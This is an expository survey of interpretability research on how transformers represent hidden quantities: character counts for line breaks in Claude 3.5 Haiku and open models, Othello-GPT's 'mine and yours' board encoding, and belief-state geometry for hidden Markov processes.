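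They then inserted @@ into the aluminium prompt, where it has no such function, without changing the line's length. The heads attended partly to the @@, and the model no longer predicted the newline reliably. The researchers call this a visual illusion, comparing it to drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter, but they do not claim that the causes are the same. The model also answered wrongly when they inserted @@ and asked it directly which of two lines was shorter.

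The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters to check whether any odd characters would disrupt the newline prediction. The original probability of a newline was 0.79. Most pairs lowered it moderately and left the newline as the most likely token, but a few disrupted the prediction severely, and most of these looked like code or separators. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to reduce the newline's probability more. This supports the proposed mechanism, since the researchers had predicted from the heads' behaviour that @@ would disrupt the count.

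### Replications in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat the original measurements. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of the analysis on open-weight models, using 1,000 web documents with lines of up to 150 characters. The table shows how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged, how well a linear probe recovered the count at the best layer, and how much of the variation among the averages lay in three directions. For two models, newline accuracy is available only as a range for the whole family.

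| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer | Variation in count explained by probe | Variation in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 86.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 85.2% | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 72.4% | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 74.4% | 95.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% | 18 | 49.1% | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% | 6 | 36.3% | 78.8% |

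The averages again form a smooth curve, except in GPT-2, where the pattern is less regular. But the layer where the count is easiest to read comes later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and is never one of the first two. The curve is also simpler, with three directions capturing most of what took six in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This may be partly because T-Tech used a single line width, while Gurnee and colleagues used 28. The curve also rotates in different directions in different models.

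A count that a probe can decode is not enough for good line breaks. The two Pythia models have almost equal probe scores, but the larger one predicts newlines far more often. Gemma-3-4B has a low probe score, although its family does well. The smaller Pythia model may lack some of the later steps, and Gemma-3-4B may represent the count in a form that a linear probe decodes poorly, but T-Tech did not test either explanation.

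T-Tech also examined publicly available sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. As in the original study, many features respond to a limited range of character counts. One Llama feature is most active at about 62 characters. Another language model writes the published descriptions of such features from examples of text that activate them. These descriptions often sound plausible but miss the features' connection with position. Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty when they read such examples themselves. They saw dozens of features related to newlines, but could tell what each one tracked only by testing it on text with known line widths.

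T-Tech's probes do not show that the open models use the curve. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses it. They too found a helix-like curve at layer 5, with 96.8% of the variation in three directions. Removing these directions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

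They then trained the model to form a more regular helix by pulling its average activations for each count towards the corresponding point on an ideal helix. This training never rewarded a correct newline, but it reduced the model's average error in placing its first line break from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on correct line breaks reduced the error to 4.6.

The improvement did not come from the helix alone. When Todd and colleagues copied only the helix from either trained model into the original, the error never fell below 12.9. Ordinary training produced the best line breaks while barely changing the helix. The experiments confirm that the model uses the helix, but suggest that something other than its regularity mainly limits accuracy.

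### Other things that models count

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes a similar mechanism for counting words in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When asked to write sentences of a given length that ended in a given word, the model did so almost perfectly up to ten words. Three attention heads compare the current position with the target, and their combined output is largest just before the end. As with the boundary heads, their individual outputs peak at different distances from the end.

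The same heads are active when the prompt states no length. If a prompt contains two random strings of 40 characters, the model predicts that a third will be about as long. It stores the length at each string's closing mark. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at these marks with those from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the heads' keys and queries lie on two curves that align when the position matches the target. The heads are also used in other tasks, including laying out tables in plain text.

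Not every ordered quantity takes this form. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined bracket depth, code indentation, column position in tables and number size in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. The averages for bracket depth and table columns varied mostly along one direction. Those for indentation needed two or three directions, and those for number size needed four or five and showed no clear order. Bassi and Tomar suggest that a simple curve forms when the model can read the quantity from the current token without having to gather it from several positions.

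The character count only partly fits this rule. It depends on every token since the last newline, yet it forms an orderly curve, though in several dimensions. The bracket result is also weaker than it looks. In one of the Gemma models, the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, so the single direction may mainly separate depth zero from the rest. Bassi and Tomar tested whether removing the main directions harmed their probes, but not whether it changed the models' output.

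### How the need to break lines leads to a count

Models presumably learn to count characters because the count helps them predict newlines. The ablations support this explanation, since removing the count harms newline prediction and little else. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, predicts newlines correctly 19.7% of the time, while the smaller Pythia-410m does so 63.8% of the time. T-Tech suspect that the models differ because they saw different amounts of formatted text. Nobody has tested this by training the same network on text with and without fixed-width lines.

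Chaudhari's work for the 2026 ICML conference, *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, provides more direct evidence by following a small transformer as it learned to predict line breaks in artificial text with one line width. The curve for the character count formed abruptly, just as the network began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the space that contains the curve had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve took shape. The change had the characteristics of an escape from a saddle point, a region where training progresses slowly until it moves in a direction that reduces the error. Smaller initial weights delayed the change. Because the network did not have to infer the fixed line width, the study provides little evidence about how models learn to compare a count with a variable width.

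The output can therefore lead a model to represent a quantity that is not explicit in its tokens. It is still unknown how much the tokeniser affects the form of that representation, because none of these studies changed only the tokeniser. T-Tech's models have different tokenisers but also differ in other ways.

A model that reads single characters could count line length more easily, but deciding when to break the line would be harder. Every token would have length one, so the heads would not need to correct for long and short tokens. But after "morning" in the ferry line, the model would have to choose between a newline and a space before writing any of the seven letters in "between", so it would need to estimate the whole word's length in advance. A model with ordinary tokens can often take that length from the single token it is about to emit.

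## Othello-GPT: pieces encoded as mine and yours

Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, has to predict legal moves without ever receiving the board, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku has to infer the length of a line from tokens that do not show it. It has become a standard example in interpretability research, partly because it encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", as a player might describe them, rather than as black or white, as a spectator would.

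### A board inferred from moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no legal move misses a turn.

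Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer only to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token stands for one of the 60 squares that players can fill. It does not show who made the move, and nothing in the input indicates that D3 and D4 are neighbours. Because the moves were random, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

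After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate on games the model had never seen was still only 0.02%, so memorised games do not explain the model's accuracy.

### Two sets of labels

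To test whether the model tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer, not much better than 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the standpoint of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, compared with 75.0% when the labels were black, white and empty. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and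 found almost the same gap, 99.5% against 75.8%.

The gap arises because a disc's colour is the product of ownership (m) and whose turn it is (p), as in the earlier board-game example. A linear probe cannot compute this product, and the four possible cases show why.

| Player to move | Disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black (p = +1) | Mine (m = +1) | Black |
| Black (p = +1) | Yours (m = −1) | White |
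| White (p = −1) | Mine (m = +1) | White |
| White (p = −1) | Yours (m = −1) | Black |

Suppose a linear probe computes αm + βp + c and outputs "black" if the result is positive and "white" if it is negative. The two black rows require α + β + c > 0 and −α − β + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two white rows require −α + β + c < 0 and α − β + c < 0, and adding these gives c < 0, so no choice of α, β and c satisfies all four inequalities. A non-linear probe can in effect multiply m by p, which is presumably why Li and colleagues' non-linear probes succeeded. The failure of the linear probes also suggests that the model doesn't store a second copy of the board in black and white, at least not in a form that a linear probe could read.

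A linear probe trained on black and white labels can still identify empty squares, since these are labelled the same way in the mine and yours scheme. They are also easy to detect, because a square stays empty until its token appears in the input. In Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads.

This ability alone produces a score close to 75%. After t moves, 60 − t squares are empty. Averaged over positions after 1 to 59 moves, 30 of the 64 squares are empty and 34 are occupied. A probe that gets every empty square right and guesses the colour of the others therefore has an expected accuracy of

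(30 + 34/2) / 64 = 47/64 ≈ 73.4%

The averages match the real data closely. Li and colleagues report that always answering "empty" is wrong 52.95% of the time, and 34/64 is 53.1%. The remaining point or two may arise because the player who has just moved tends to have more discs. After black's first move, there are four black discs and one white. A linear probe that can detect whose turn it is could use this imbalance to predict colours slightly better than chance.

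### Editing the board inside the model

Nanda and colleagues then edited this board to test whether the model uses it. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed.

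Across 1,000 test positions, the unedited model made an average of 2.72 errors measured against the altered board. Adding the probe direction reduced this to 0.10. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which adjusts the activations step by step until a non-linear probe gives the desired answer, reduced it to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which lowered the average from 2.73 to 0.02. These results are strong evidence that the model predicts moves using an internal representation of the board that encodes pieces as mine and yours.

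A set of linear probes needs 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares, and does not show whether the squares have anything in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, therefore trained a probe that scores a square s and a label c as

score = rₛᵀ B f_c

where rₛ is a vector for the square, f_c is a vector for the label, and B is a matrix computed from the model's activations. All squares share the same three label vectors. With only two dimensions for the labels and little more than half the parameters of the linear probes, this probe also reached 99% accuracy. One of the two main axes of the label vectors separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. Edits based on this probe left almost no errors, even when Lee and colleagues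 changed several squares at once. The distinction between mine and yours therefore seems to be a shared part of the code, which the model combines with each square.

### How the model works out who owns a disc

A disc initially belongs to the player who placed it. The tokens don't name that player, but turns normally alternate, so the order of the moves is enough to identify them. The latest move is the opponent's, the one before it is the current player's, and so on back to the start of the game.

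Nanda and colleagues found two attention heads in Othello-GPT's first layer that attend only to the current player's moves and three that attend only to the opponent's. In the model that Hazineh and colleagues trained, nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers are of these two kinds, but only about a quarter are in the last layer.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) notes that Othello players must sometimes pass. Othello-GPT's vocabulary has no token for a pass, so after one pass the odd-numbered moves are no longer black's. Nanda and colleagues defined "mine" by odd and even steps, and their high accuracy suggests that passes have little effect on the overall figures. Positions after a pass would still show whether the model has inferred who is to move or simply alternates. The model does encode something about turns, since Cao and colleagues trained linear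 probes that could distinguish moves made out of turn from other illegal moves.

The model also has to account for discs that have changed colour since they were placed. With only eight layers, the transformer cannot replay a game of up to 60 moves one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues found that it encodes which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted this "flipped" direction for one such disc, the average number of errors against the altered board fell from 1.69 to 0.49. This encoding is also relative to the current move, because a disc counts as flipped only on the move that flips it.

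### Why this frame suits the task

Take a row in which C3 is empty, D3 and E3 hold white discs, and F3 holds a black one. If black is to move, C3 is legal, and the row reads

empty | yours | yours | mine

If all the colours are swapped and white is to move, C3 is again legal and the row is the same when read as mine and yours. A model that encodes discs this way can use one rule for both players, while a model that encoded them as black and white would need a rule for each player and would have to check whose turn it was before applying either. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, count 1,036 patterns of this kind that can make a move legal, which would become 2,072 if discs were encoded as black and white.

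In the mine-and-yours frame, every disc changes its label on every turn. A program that stored the board and updated it after each move would need extra work to relabel every disc. A transformer computes the board again at each position from the sequence of moves, so the relabelling probably adds little computation.

Designers of game-playing programs often choose to represent the board relative to the player. The Stratego program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), for example, receives the board as a stack of grids, some marking the player's pieces and others giving the opponent's point of view. Othello-GPT's designers did not impose such a representation. The explanation from symmetry is plausible, but researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and Nanda and colleagues call the encoding sensible only "in hindsight".

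### Late in the game

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the model's top predictions were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the first one where their probes read all 64 squares correctly. This became more common towards the end of the game. It suggests that the model doesn't always work out the board first and then derive the legal moves from it. The moves still sometimes came first when the researchers required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made the legal moves legal.

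The model may have a shortcut for these positions. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the model could do well using the empty squares and a few facts about their surroundings. But it still uses its representation of the board. When Nanda and colleagues edited discs in that representation after move 30, the errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11.

Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game, and suspect that the model relies on surface statistics later in the game. Their result differs from that of Nanda and colleagues partly because they edited one layer at a time, while Nanda and colleagues edited all of them. After a change at a single layer, the model can still use information it has already extracted from the original board. Both findings are consistent with a model that combines the board with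 other cues, which matter more as the game goes on.

### One board or many local rules

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the model has learnt a large collection of independent rules, each concerning a small part of the board, rather than a compact procedure for playing Othello. For example, if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, one rule shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule applies regardless of who owned B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the result.

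Lin and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect the patterns that make a move legal. Using a fairly strict measure of detection, they found neurons in layers 4 to 6 for 90.6% of the 1,036 patterns. But switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of only 1.5%, so no single neuron has much effect. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a compact algorithm operating alongside the rules.

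*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the state of every square and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off all the neurons that responded to one pattern for a given square. For squares outside the central area, the probability of a move to that square fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in 7.9% of those where a different pattern did. The model therefore used these neurons for some predictions, but it usually had other ways of predicting the move. The researchers gave the trees each square as mine, yours or empty, so the trees' success does not show that black and white labels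 would have worked less well.

Readers who commented on Lin and colleagues' article questioned whether the contrast between rules and an algorithm is sharp. Any program that checks for legal moves must examine each square and direction, and if it does this in parallel, it will look like many unrelated local checks. One reader also pointed out that a transformer cannot use the finished boards from earlier positions to compute the current one, so it has few alternatives to combining partial evidence.

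The objection concerns how the model computes the board and does little to weaken the evidence that the model represents it. The local rules change how the model represents squares as mine, yours or empty, and the pattern neurons respond to the resulting representation. Editing that representation changes the predicted moves in the way the rules of Othello require.

### Smaller models, other architectures and chess

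Even shallow networks can learn the mine-and-yours code. Hazineh and colleagues trained models with one to eight layers, and the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, played legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes could read the code from the first layer of every model with similar accuracy, around 90% in the eight-layer one. Changing the encoded board changed the predictions as expected in a model with four layers and one head, but not in one-layer models. This may be because a one-layer model has no later layers that could use the code.

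The results also depend on the training games. When Li and colleagues trained a second model on about 140,000 games, mostly from championships, 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal. Cao and colleagues report that Vafa and colleagues later found that such a model may accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. The strong results therefore apply mainly to models trained on millions of random games.

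Karvonen (2024) suspected that the problem was a lack of data rather than the use of human games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen trained models with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human chess games, written in standard notation with one token per character. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy. Karvonen then edited the model's internal board to remove a piece it was about to move. The edit raised the share of its moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%.

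These results show that a model can also learn a usable board representation from human games, but they do not test whether it encodes pieces as mine and yours or as white and black. Karvonen adopted the mine-and-yours labels from Nanda and colleagues and trained separate probes for white's moves and black's. When white is always the player to move, "white" and "mine" describe the same pieces, so a linear probe does equally well with either label. Chess would suit a proper comparison because its symmetry is less simple. White's pawns move up the board and black's down, so one rule serves both players only if the model also turns the board round.

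In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and found that the models' board features were very similar. This makes it less likely that the board representation is peculiar to one architecture. Their method does not label the discs, so it cannot show whether the models encode them as mine and yours or as black and white.

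### Changing the game

The experiments so far show that Othello-GPT uses the mine-and-yours frame, but they don't show that its interface or task is the reason. A test would need to change one of these and see whether the frame changes too. The closest attempt is *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), which trained the same kind of network on several versions of the game. In one version, only the outermost two trapped discs in a line change colour. In another, a move is legal if it is next to any of the player's own discs, and trapped discs disappear. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked in every version.

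Chawla and colleagues also changed the input by scrambling which token stands for which square, and trained one model on both the ordinary and the scrambled game. The probe directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03, but a single rotation at each layer raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions. The model had learnt the same arrangement of the board twice, in different orientations. The tokens were already arbitrary labels, so scrambling them changed neither the information the model received nor its task, and there was little reason to expect a different frame.

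In all these versions, whether a move is legal depends on which player is about to make it, so mine and yours remain the convenient terms. No published experiment appears to have given Othello-GPT a task for which absolute colour would be more useful. Such an experiment could use the same games and tokens but train the model to output black's legal moves at every step, even when white is to move. A legal square would then always be an empty one followed, in a straight line, by one or more white discs and then a black disc. A model that encoded pieces as mine and yours would also have to check whose turn it was.

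If linear probes for black and white succeeded on such a model and those for mine and yours failed, the form of the output would have determined the frame. If the mine-and-yours encoding persisted, the cause might be the input, where only the alternation of moves shows who placed each disc. Adding the player's colour to every token, while leaving the original task unchanged, would test that explanation separately.

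## Belief states: encoding what the observer can know

The moves of an Othello game determine the contents of every square, so Othello-GPT can in principle work out the board with certainty. Most inputs leave more uncertainty. Half of a chat log may not show whether the writer is joking, so a model that predicts the rest can at best encode how likely each possibility is. Computational mechanics, a theory that makes this idea precise, implies that a good next-token predictor should encode an observer's probabilities over the hidden states of whatever produces the text. These probabilities depend on what the observer can see as well as on the world.

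### Hidden Markov processes and belief updating

A hidden Markov process moves at random between states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols. Both the symbol and the next state depend only on the current state. For each symbol x, the entry in row i and column j of a matrix Tₓ is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j.

The observer's belief state η is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, given the symbols so far. The term is technical and does not imply that a model believes anything. When a new symbol x arrives, the observer multiplies the belief by the matrix for that symbol, then divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to one:

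η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ)

As an illustration, suppose that a machine has two states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. After each step, a sensor reports "a" or "b" and is right 90% of the time. The matrix for "a" has the rows

- from A: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- from B: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

An observer who starts from (0.5, 0.5) and reads "a" gets (0.45, 0.05), which becomes (0.9, 0.1) after division by the total. A second "a" gives (0.738, 0.018), which becomes about (0.98, 0.02). The table compares this sensor with one that is right only 60% of the time.

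| Readings | Belief in A with the 90% sensor | Belief in A with the 60% sensor |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| a, a | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| a, b | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The machine is the same in both columns, but the best representation of it differs. It follows from the information-theoretic limit that neither observer can encode the hidden state itself, because the readings never reveal it for certain. The theory also gives an exact set of numbers for every sequence of readings, which researchers can compare with a network's activations.

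### A fractal in a small transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using transformers with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. In their version, each state persists with probability 0.9 and emits its own symbol 85% of the time.

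A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each of the three symbols maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it. After two symbols there are nine possible copies, each smaller still, and so on, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal.

The researchers trained a network only to predict the next symbol. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of its final-layer activations that came closest to the three probabilities. Plotted in the triangle, these sums reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a regression fitted to 20% of the data worked almost as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle, which shows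 that it cannot produce the fractal from just any activations.

A probe that appears to find belief states in a network trained on Mess3 may instead be reading the network's predictions, because in this process the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief. The same is true of the two-state machine. With the 90% sensor, if the belief in A is b, the next reading is "a" with probability 0.18 + 0.64b, so b can be calculated from that probability.

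For this reason, Shai and colleagues also used a process called RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next bit. No single layer represented these beliefs well, but a linear map from the activations of all layers together recovered them. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-bit probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). This test is weaker than the one with Mess3, because a linear map from a few hundred activations can place 36 well-separated clusters almost anywhere. Even so, the network must have distinguished between situations that call for the same next prediction.

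### What good prediction requires

Another process from the same paper shows why a network would represent them separately. It repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, and the observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. After reading 0, 1, the observer knows that a random bit comes next. After 1, 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be the 0 that starts a cycle or the 1 that follows it. The next symbol is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either history. If it is 0, however, the symbol after that must be 0 when the history was 0, 1 and 1 when the history was 1, 0.

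A recurrent network carries forward only its current activations, so it would lose accuracy later if it merged these two histories. To predict as well as possible, it has to keep every distinction that affects any future symbol, a requirement called predictive sufficiency. A transformer can use earlier tokens directly, so this requirement does not directly apply to it. Shai and colleagues hypothesise that the needed information is present somewhere across the layers at each position, which is consistent with their RRXOR results.

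Predictive sufficiency does not determine the format. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) calls a quantity bₜ, computed from the history, a belief state if

E[f(future) | bₜ] = E[f(future) | history]

for every bounded function f of the future tokens. If bₜ satisfies this condition, so does any reversible transformation of it. A network could replace the beliefs 0.98 and 0.67 with their log-odds, about 3.7 and 0.7, or with their cubes, and lose nothing. In the same way, good prediction requires Othello-GPT to keep track of the board but does not decide between "black" and "mine".

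Perfect prediction does not require a linear layout. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights chosen by hand by Rick Goldstein, that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. The linear layout is therefore an empirical finding about trained networks. A linear format may make the belief update easier to compute, because the update is a matrix multiplication followed by a rescaling, but this is a guess about training and does not follow from the theory of prediction.

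### How attention constrains the update

The exact update is sequential because each belief depends on the one before, but an attention layer processes all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 handle this difference.

After attention, the activations form a different fractal from the one formed by the true beliefs. It closely matches a simpler calculation, which starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each token, equal to how much that token alone would change the belief about the current state. The correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step back to the token, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. With x = 0.15 the factor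 is 0.55, so a token three steps back has about 17% of its original influence. The attention weights followed this decay and hardly depended on which symbols the tokens were.

The two-state machine shows when such a sum works. Its decay factor is 0.8. With the 60% sensor, one "a" raises the belief in A by 0.1, so two give

0.5 + 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.68

which is close to the exact value of 0.67. With the 90% sensor, the sum is

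0.5 + 0.4 + 0.32 = 1.22

which is not a probability at all. Adding separate corrections is accurate only when each reading carries little information. In the networks of Piotrowski and colleagues, the feedforward network after the attention layer makes up for this by bending the intermediate pattern into the true one. The simple formula also fitted the attention output less well when the symbols were very informative.

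If x is greater than 1/3, the decay factor is negative, and a token should alternately raise and lower the belief as it moves further back in the sequence. Because attention weights cannot be negative, networks with one attention head learnt an incomplete version of the belief pattern and predicted less well. Networks with two heads used one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones. The architecture therefore shapes the intermediate representation, although with enough heads the final one comes close to the theoretical pattern whether the decay factor is positive or negative.

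Other architectures can reach the same final pattern. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, recovered belief patterns with linear maps from transformers, LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks. The fits were much worse for networks with random weights. No finite set of hidden states could generate two of their processes, but an observer can still track each with a few numbers. For one of these processes, the numbers follow the mathematics of a single quantum bit, though the networks use no quantum hardware. The most compact belief is therefore not always a set of probabilities over definite states, so a researcher who looks only for such probabilities may be looking for the wrong thing.

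### Changing what the observer sees

When several hidden processes run at once, a network can track them jointly or separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. Each combination of outputs had its own token, 432 in all, so no individual token showed that it had five parts. A joint belief varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. In transformers with a 120-dimensional residual stream, 95% of the variation in activations ended up in 11 dimensions, whereas the joint belief would need 135 to capture the same share. The five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Recurrent networks also came closer to the separate form, though the wider ones spread their activations over more dimensions.

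The researchers then passed the output of the same five processes through a noisy channel, which replaced some tokens with random ones before they reached the network. An observer who cannot tell which tokens are genuine has to let evidence about one process affect beliefs about the others. If a token looks implausible for the first process, it is more likely to be noise and is therefore weaker evidence about the second. Keeping a separate belief about each process now loses information. Yet at every noise level, the networks first settled into this separate form, which takes about 10 dimensions. With little noise they kept it throughout training, and otherwise they later expanded to improve their predictions. Training can therefore favour a compact representation even when a larger one would predict better.

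An observer who sees less of a process can need a more complicated representation of it. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of agents that respond to each other's outputs, and trained transformers to predict either both agents' tokens or only one agent's. An observer who sees both agents' tokens can keep a separate belief about each agent, which takes 8 dimensions in total. If one agent's tokens are hidden, the observer must also track how the agents' states are correlated, which takes about 22.

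The trained networks changed in the predicted direction. With both agents visible, 95% of the variation lay in 16 dimensions on average, and with one hidden it lay in 27. In all ten comparisons, across five randomly generated processes, the number was higher with one agent hidden. The dimension counts did not match the theoretical numbers, and they varied a good deal between processes. Hiding tokens also changes what the network has to predict, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the input from the effect of the task. It is still a direct test of the interface, because the agents behave identically in both versions.

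Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether networks use such beliefs. In a pair of agents whose tokens were both visible, they replaced the part of the activations that encodes the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those implied by the new combination of beliefs. This kind of editing did not work well for some other processes.

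### Tests in large language models

The evidence now extends to large language models, though the strongest results there come from artificial sequences. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, strings of 20,000 letters containing sequences such as "F Q V F Q". The strings came from 40 hidden Markov processes on which the models had not been trained. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that point, linear probes recovered the belief state with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer, while probes trained on shuffled beliefs failed.

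Some of this fit has other explanations. When Balcells and colleagues gave the models strings with only short-range patterns, it was still surprisingly easy to decode the beliefs that an observer of the full process would hold. Strings from the full process did better in most cases, but not all. The researchers also checked whether the true next-letter probabilities could explain the probes' success. These probabilities could not explain it for two of the four families of processes, and for a third the result depended on the settings. For Mess3, explanations based on beliefs and on next-letter probabilities are indistinguishable. The models' predictions were also less accurate than the probes might suggest. Qwen3.5-9B typically did about as well as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters, although its activations seemed to contain more information than its output reflected.

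Balcells and colleagues then changed the encoded belief at the last ten letters. In the final third of the layers, this shifted the models' predictions towards those the new belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not. The models therefore use something in this part of the activations, but it may be only the component that determines the next letter, which usually changes when the belief does. Whether the models use the rest of the belief for later predictions is unresolved.

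Beliefs about continuous quantities may have a more complex format. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models' estimates of numerical distributions lie on curved manifolds. The surface for mean and spread together was not simply the sum of a curve for each. A single linear map may therefore miss part of the structure.

Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known hidden state to it. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions at each token. The directions were assigned places on a ring, and the active one usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens before switching to one of its two neighbours. A new 110-million-parameter transformer, trained only on the resulting text,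 encoded the best possible belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49.

A second transformer learnt from text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven. When Jerpelea tested it on the ring text, it scored 0.41. Most of the first model's score therefore comes from recognising the current direction by its effect on the words, and only about 0.08 from having learnt which changes are likely. In support of this, the two models did equally well on text before the first change, where knowledge of the ring cannot help.

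The ring also appeared in the average activations for the eight directions. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted best, but only in the model trained on the ring text. These averages show how the model arranges the eight directions. They are distinct from the belief state, which is a set of probabilities that changes with every token.

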